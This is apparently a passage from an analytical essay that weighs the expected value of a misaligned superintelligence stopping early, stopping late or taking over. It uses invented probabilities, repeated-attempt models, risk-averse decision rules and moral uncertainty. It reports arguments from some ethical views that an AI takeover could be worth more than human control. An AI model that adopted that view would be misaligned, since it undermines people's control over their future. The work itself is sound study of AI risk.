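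A hedonist would prefer contented AIs to people, but only because the AIs in this example have more happiness. A hedonist who expected AIs to be unconscious would value a takeover the same as an empty Earth. On this preference view, a takeover by the same unconscious AI is worth more than a human future, which some people will take as a reason to reject the view. Someone who counts only suffering would value the unconscious AI and the empty Earth equally, and both above a future governed by people.

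On the human-centred view, every future without people is worth zero, but its supporters disagree about futures in which some people survive. Those who care most about the human species might accept a hundred-year delay in curing ageing if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would leave the 8 billion people alive today far worse off, because the lower risk would save 80 million of them on average, while nearly all of them would die before the cure arrived. If a takeover left only ten thousand people alive, supporters who care most about the species would see it as far better than extinction, while those who care about the people alive now would see it as almost equally bad.

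## Combining the probabilities with the values

Nobody knows the probabilities or the values well enough to calculate the expected value of a misaligned superintelligence. Invented numbers can still show which inputs matter most, so the numbers here are invented unless they come from a named source.

Let immediate human extinction be worth 0 and a well-aligned superintelligence 1. Suppose that, on a human-centred scale, an early stop is worth 0.9, a late stop 0.2 and a takeover 0.05. If a misaligned system has a 40% chance of stopping early, a 20% chance of stopping late and a 40% chance of taking over for good, its expected value is

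0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.42

An early stop leaves people roughly where they would have been without the system, so the figure of 0.9 means they would accept a 10% risk of extinction to get a well-aligned superintelligence. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the corresponding figure is about 0.997 when risk aversion is 1.5, and 0.55 when it is 1.

Building this misaligned system loses 0.9 − 0.42 = 0.48. Building it would break even only if a takeover were worth 1.25, which is more than a well-aligned superintelligence is worth.

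### Moving probability between outcomes

Suppose a design change moves a probability q from outcome A to outcome B and leaves the other outcomes alone. The expected value loses q × V_A and gains q × V_B, so

change in EV = q(V_B − V_A)

The choice of baseline has no effect because only the difference between the two values matters. The table gives the formula's results for shifts of 0.1. On the impartial scales, an early stop is still worth 0.9, but a late stop is worth 0.1.

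| Scale | Expected value | Early stop → takeover | Late stop → takeover | Early stop → late stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred (takeover worth 0.05) | 0.42 | −0.085 | −0.015 | −0.07 |
| Impartial, takeover worth 0.4 | 0.54 | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.08 |
| Impartial, takeover worth −0.5 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

A takeover is worse than an early stop on all three scales. Turning a late stop into a takeover makes little difference to humanity, and its impartial effect depends on whether the AI's world is good or bad. The last column shows that, on the human-centred scale, delaying a stall until people depend on the system does almost as much damage as turning the stall into a takeover.

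The value of a late stop is very uncertain. For a stop after thirty years, Growiec and Prettner's formula gave values from about 0.06 to 0.9, depending on the discount rate and on how many people survived. At 0.9, timing would make no difference, and preventing a takeover would matter just as much after people had become dependent as before.

Displacing aliens could also make a takeover's impartial value negative, as Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) notes. Suppose the aliens would have used half the resources within reach, and an AI that creates nothing of value takes half their share. If the aliens would have used resources as well as people do, the takeover is worth −0.25 × 0.9, or about −0.23.

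*Longtermism, risk, and extinction* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, as suggesting that learning how to value "paperclipping" could be as useful as learning how likely it is. The formula supports this, since doubling the difference in value between two outcomes has the same effect as doubling the probability shifted from one to the other.

Most real measures move probability between several outcomes at once. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines a donation to a charity that tries to secure a long, happy future. It lowers the chance of early extinction by 6ε, where ε is tiny, and raises the chances of a long happy future by 3ε, a fairly good one by 2ε and a long miserable one by ε. If these futures are worth u, w, v and −t in that order, the donation changes expected value by

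ε(3w + 2v − t − 6u)

The donation can therefore be worthwhile even though it makes the worst future more likely. Similarly, a stronger lock on a system's reward might turn some early stops into takeovers and others into aligned systems. On the human-centred scale, each percentage point of probability shifted to takeover would cancel the benefit of 8.5 points shifted to alignment.

### When people try again

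These calculations treat an early stop as the end of the story. Suppose instead that each attempt to build a superintelligence has a 60% chance of an early stop, a 30% chance of a takeover and a 10% chance of producing an aligned system, and that people try again after every stop. The second attempt happens only if the first one stops, the third only if the first two stop, and so on. The overall chance of a takeover is

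0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75

The other 25% of cases end with an aligned system. More frequent stops wouldn't improve these odds. If 96% of attempts stopped, 3% led to takeover and 1% succeeded, 75% of cases would still end in takeover, after an average of 24 stops instead of 1.5.

An early stop that leads to another attempt with the same odds is worth 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 1, or about 0.29, instead of 0.9. This reverses the conclusion about the stronger lock. Moving one percentage point from early stops to alignment now makes up for moving three from early stops to takeover, because those stops would probably have led to a takeover anyway.

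Growiec and Prettner's decision to count an immediate stall among the futures without a takeover is therefore right only if nobody builds another system.

What people do after a stop can change both the odds and the value of the stop. In every row below, the first attempt has the original odds, and giving up for good is worth 0.9:

| Response to an early stop | Eventual chance of takeover | Value of the first early stop |
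|---|---|---|
| Try again with the same odds | 75% | 0.29 |
| Halve the chance of takeover each time, in favour of alignment | 43% | 0.80 |
| Halve the chance of a stop each time, in favour of takeover | 82% | 0.18 |
| Give up after half of all stops | 43% | 0.73 |
| Give up after the first stop | 30% | 0.90 |

The second and third rows both describe learning, but in the third, engineers learn only how to keep the system running. This kind of learning may come more easily, because owners have good reason to repair a stall but may not notice a wrong goal.

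*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares shutting down and updating a badly misbehaving model to a carmaker's recall. The comparison fits an early stop but not a takeover, after which nobody could recall anything. This is why Growiec and Prettner say alignment leaves no room for trial and error. Early stops would give people some practice only if the stops revealed something about the faults that lead to takeover.

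*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) models how much developers can learn from testing their system. The developers start by treating 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% as equally likely values for the system's risk of catastrophe, so the average risk is 50%. A system with risk r fails each test with probability r. One failure raises the average risk to about 80%, and one pass lowers it to about 20%. The best policy is to launch quickly after good results and wait after bad ones. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

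He also expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. They might be able to do this with a stalled system, but one that had erased itself would leave less to examine.

Giving up also carries risks. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence could reduce other threats, such as those from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with other threats, and to raise it otherwise. For example, if another year of research would raise the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 51%, waiting improves humanity's chances as long as the other risks that year total less than about 2%.

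### Why published models disagree

Bostrom's simplest model reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Growiec and Prettner's. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

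(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Growiec and Prettner's planner, in their main example, refuses anything above 0.28%.

The benefit in Growiec and Prettner's model is extra consumption, while in Bostrom's it is extra years of life, all valued equally. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk in his model would fall to 33%. Bostrom also includes only people who are alive now, so the loss from extinction includes their remaining years but not the lives of later generations.

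He then lets each extra year matter less than the one before, using a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics research. In the simple model, this would lower the limit only from 97% to about 93%. In his fuller models, safety also improves over time, and in many of them the best choice is a short pause before launch.

The two models have opposite implications for the repeated attempts. A 25% chance of 1,400 years is worth 350 years, far more than the 40 that people have if they give up, so trying again is the better choice in Bostrom's model even though takeover is the likely result. This would still be true if each attempt took five years. Growiec and Prettner's planner would stop after the first failure, if not before.

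### Spread and risk aversion

Two options can have the same expected value but very different worst cases. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that an AI would create a world worth 0.4 and a one-third chance that it would create one worth −0.5. Its takeover then has an expected value of 0.1, the same as a guaranteed late stop on the impartial scales above. Someone who goes only by expected value would be indifferent between the two, although the takeover risks a terrible world.

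Pettigrew argues that expected value is the wrong rule for such choices. He describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who is choosing between two nature reserves. At the first, she is certain to see 49 new species. At the second, she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. She would see 50 species on average at the second reserve, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Diminishing returns can't explain this, because she gets the same pleasure from every new species.

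He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that gives extra weight to bad results. For a gamble with two possible results, where p is the chance of the better one, the theory gives

value = worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result)

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². The second reserve is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 species, well below 49. The uncertain takeover falls from 0.1 to −0.5 + (4/9) × 0.9 = −0.1, so the late stop is better.

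On the human-centred scale, this kind of caution lowers the value of further attempts from 0.29 to 0.11, which strengthens the case against them. On an impartial scale, it can also count against a future that people govern. If such a future has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth −1, its expected value is 0.4, but the cautious rule gives −1 + 0.49 × 2 = −0.02, slightly worse than an empty world. Pettigrew therefore argues that a sufficiently risk-averse person who adds up happiness and suffering should prefer to hasten human extinction. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he is agnostic about what to conclude and expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject the ethical assumptions behind it.

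A reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argues that even strong risk aversion wouldn't justify hastening extinction, because it might be better to reduce the future dangers directly. That is a good answer for anyone who can reduce them, but it wouldn't help someone forced to choose between extinction and a future that nobody could improve, such as one under permanent AI control.

Philosophers also disagree about whose caution should count. Pettigrew would combine the risk attitudes of everyone the choice affects, giving more weight to the cautious. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that no known principle for combining these attitudes is acceptable when the choice also determines who will exist. A takeover that replaced people with digital minds would determine who will exist.

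### When probability and value rise together

So far, each outcome's probability and value have been separate inputs, but both depend on how capable the system is. A more capable system is more likely to take control and can do more with it.

Suppose a superintelligence is equally likely to be weak or strong by the standards of superintelligence. The weak kind takes over 20% of the time and creates a world worth 0.1, while the strong kind takes over 80% of the time and creates one worth 0.5. The average probability is 50% and the average value is 0.3, so multiplying the averages gives 0.15. The correct contribution to expected value is

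0.5 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.21

If both worlds were bad rather than good, the contribution would be −0.21 instead of −0.15. The link makes takeover's contribution larger in magnitude, whether it is positive or negative.

Forethought finds a similar problem in its own model, which multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century by the expected value of the future that follows. In one of its examples, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best feasible one, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average future is worth 10%. But 95% of the catastrophe risk is in the badly run world, so preventing a catastrophe saves a future worth only 1.9% on average. Using the 10% figure in the shift formula would overstate the benefit about fivefold.

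Forethought also describes an opposite effect. If software could get far more ability out of each calculation, AI might become dangerous faster, but good futures could also contain more value. Preventing a takeover would then be worth more than average, because takeovers would be most likely where the potential was greatest. Forethought thinks the first effect is probably stronger but calls this debatable.

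### Uncertainty about ethics

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines expected value using the correct way of valuing outcomes or, if there is no correct one, the way we would prefer after reflection. Nobody knows which way that is. One response is to give each ethical view a probability and average over the views, as we do over outcomes.

This requires a common unit, which the views don't supply. Suppose a hedonist gives human control a score of 45 and a takeover by contented AIs 75, while a human-centred view gives them 10 and 0. If c is the probability that the human-centred view is right, the takeover has the higher average when

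30 × (1 − c) > 10 × c

The takeover has the higher average whenever c is below 75%. But the human-centred scores could just as well have been 100 and 0, since multiplying them all by ten changes nothing within that view. The takeover would then have the higher average only if c were below 23%.

We could rescale the views so that the gap between the best and worst outcome is the same for each. With only these two outcomes, the threshold becomes 50%, so we always follow the more probable view. But suppose we add a third outcome, a takeover that creates suffering workers, which scores −30 on the hedonist view and 0 on the human-centred view. The hedonist scores now cover a wider range, so rescaling shrinks the hedonist gap between human control and contented AIs, and the threshold falls to 22%. Someone who gives the human-centred view a 40% chance would prefer contented AIs before we add the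 third outcome and human control afterwards, even though those two futures haven't changed.
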